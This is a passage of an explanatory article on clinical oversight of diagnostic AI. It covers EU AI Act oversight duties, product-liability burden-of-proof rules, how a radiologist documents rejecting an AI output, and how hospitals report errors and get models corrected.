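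Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have a bleed. At these rates, radiologists would miss about 11 bleeds. The AI would flag those 11 and about 1,140 scans without a bleed, so it would be right in roughly one in a hundred of the cases where it disagreed with a negative reading. Rechecking each of these scans for two minutes would take about 38 hours in total, or three and a half hours for each bleed found. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding a missed brain bleed, but someone would have to provide the staff time.

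Radiologists' experience fits this calculation. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, while 33 trusted it when it agreed. Twenty-two thought the time spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits. But a lawsuit will concern the one warning in a hundred that was right, and jurors will not hear about the 99 false alarms unless the defence presents the figures.

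### Oversight duties and the time to meet them

Article 14(4) of the AI Act requires providers to supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system too readily;
- interpret its output correctly;
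- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The Act places these duties on companies and institutions, not directly on the doctor. Under Article 26, which will apply to most diagnostic software from August 2028, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

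Professional bodies address doctors directly. The UK's General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US bodies that license doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors should be able to give their reasons for following an AI recommendation and should document their reasons for departing from one. The American Medical Association, which is not a regulator, says that medical decisions should generally involve a human who can override the model.

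A clinician with a few minutes per case has time to override an output and record why, but not to work out the system's limits. The hospital therefore has to teach her the system's local error rates and known failure modes beforehand, and show the important ones beside the output. Staying aware of automation bias is the hardest duty to fulfil, since wrong outputs misled clinicians in experiments even when they had committed to a diagnosis first.

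Hospitals can limit the work by requiring a second look only for the most dangerous disagreements. If a hospital gives a radiologist 30 seconds per scan and then says she was overseeing the software, an auditor should fault the hospital, because the "support" in Article 26 surely includes enough time to look at the scan.

### Claims against the manufacturer

Physicians interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* accepted responsibility for their decisions but pointed out that they do not control how AI systems work. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for a patient to claim against the company that controls the system.

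The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but does not have to show that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong output is therefore not enough to prove a defect. If a manufacturer openly states that its software detects 77% of cases, users should expect it to miss some.

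The directive eases the burden of proof in several steps:

1. If the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer does not disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
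3. If the patient still faces excessive difficulties because of technical or scientific complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided he shows that they are likely.
4. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive's recitals give having to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of excessive difficulty. A patient may therefore succeed without an explanation of the model if he has other evidence that it probably failed.

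If the new rules covered the software that missed the man's lung cancer in March, the biopsy, the visible nodule and the score of 0.62 on the second run would make his claim plausible. The court could then order the manufacturer to disclose the version history and test results. The manufacturer would probably rebut the claim if it showed that the model had also scored the original film at 0.62 and that the hospital had raised the threshold to 0.70. The patient would then have to pursue the hospital for negligence.

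Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older software stays under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software or contain these presumptions. An update that substantially modifies older software can bring it under the new rules.

The directive works between a patient and a private company only through national law. If a country is late in adopting that law, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but the patient cannot invoke the presumptions directly. An auditor should therefore look up the national act, the date it takes effect, and whether the country lets manufacturers escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, because member states may differ on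 this defence.

The directive does not cover a hospital's careless use of a sound product. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### A chart entry for a rejected output

Suppose the radiologist reads the disputed X-ray before she opens the AI's output, and then writes:

> 14:20. I read the image without AI. It shows a linear scar in the right lower lung, unchanged since the film of May 2024, and no consolidation. 14:23. The AI (version 2.3, threshold 0.50) gave pneumonia a score of 0.81 and marked the same area. I looked again and did not accept the output, because the scar explains the shadow, the patient has no fever or cough, and the blood tests are normal. A small new area behind the scar remains possible, so I requested a CT for tomorrow. I am not starting antibiotics for now. I informed the ward doctor,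 who will call if fever or breathlessness develops.

The entry shows that she had her own opinion before she saw the output and that she reconsidered it afterward. Her reasons are facts about this patient that another doctor can check. Writing "AI unreliable" would not help her, because it would apply equally to the outputs she accepts. She also admits how she could be wrong and arranges a CT that would reveal it. Even if the CT shows pneumonia, the entry will show that she decided carefully and had a safeguard in place.

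The next day she adds the result as a new entry: "CT: old scar, no consolidation. AI output wrong. Reported to AI safety lead." She should leave the first entry unchanged, because its value depends on it having been written before the CT.

A doctor may prefer to write nothing, in case the note is used against her. But if the hospital stores the AI's output, an opposing lawyer can still find that she disagreed with it, and only her reasons will be missing. The software can fill in the time, version, threshold and score, so she has only two or three sentences to write. For routine false alarms, choosing from a short list of reasons is enough.

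### From the entry to a corrected model

The hospital's AI safety lead first confirms that the software scored the right film with the right settings, then searches for similar cases. Suppose CT scans showed that 40 positive outputs over six months were wrong, and that in 15 of them the software had marked an area with an old scar. The lead can immediately warn radiologists about scars and send the manufacturer the films, scores and CT results.

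The law distinguishes this from a *serious incident*, one that led or could have led to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. Under the EU's medical device regulation, the manufacturer must report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration, and two days for a serious threat to public health. In the US, hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths connected with a device to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

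A wrong output that the radiologist caught will often fall below this threshold, but it can still contribute to a trend that must be reported. EU manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of a device's benefits and risks. They can detect such an increase only if hospitals send them these cases.

The manufacturer then looks for the cause and may retrain the model on more films of scarred lungs. It should use the CT results as labels, not the radiologists' rejections, because some rejections are wrong and the model would learn those mistakes. Before the new version goes live, the hospital adds the 15 scar films to its fixed set of past cases and retests. It also tells the radiologists who reported the films what changed, because otherwise they will soon stop reporting problems.

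Reviewing rejected outputs reveals only the errors that somebody noticed. Pozzi and colleagues point to *false confirmation*, in which the clinician and the AI agree but are both wrong. Nobody writes a chart entry about such a case, so the hospital also has to check a random sample of the outputs that clinicians agreed with against later scans and diagnoses.
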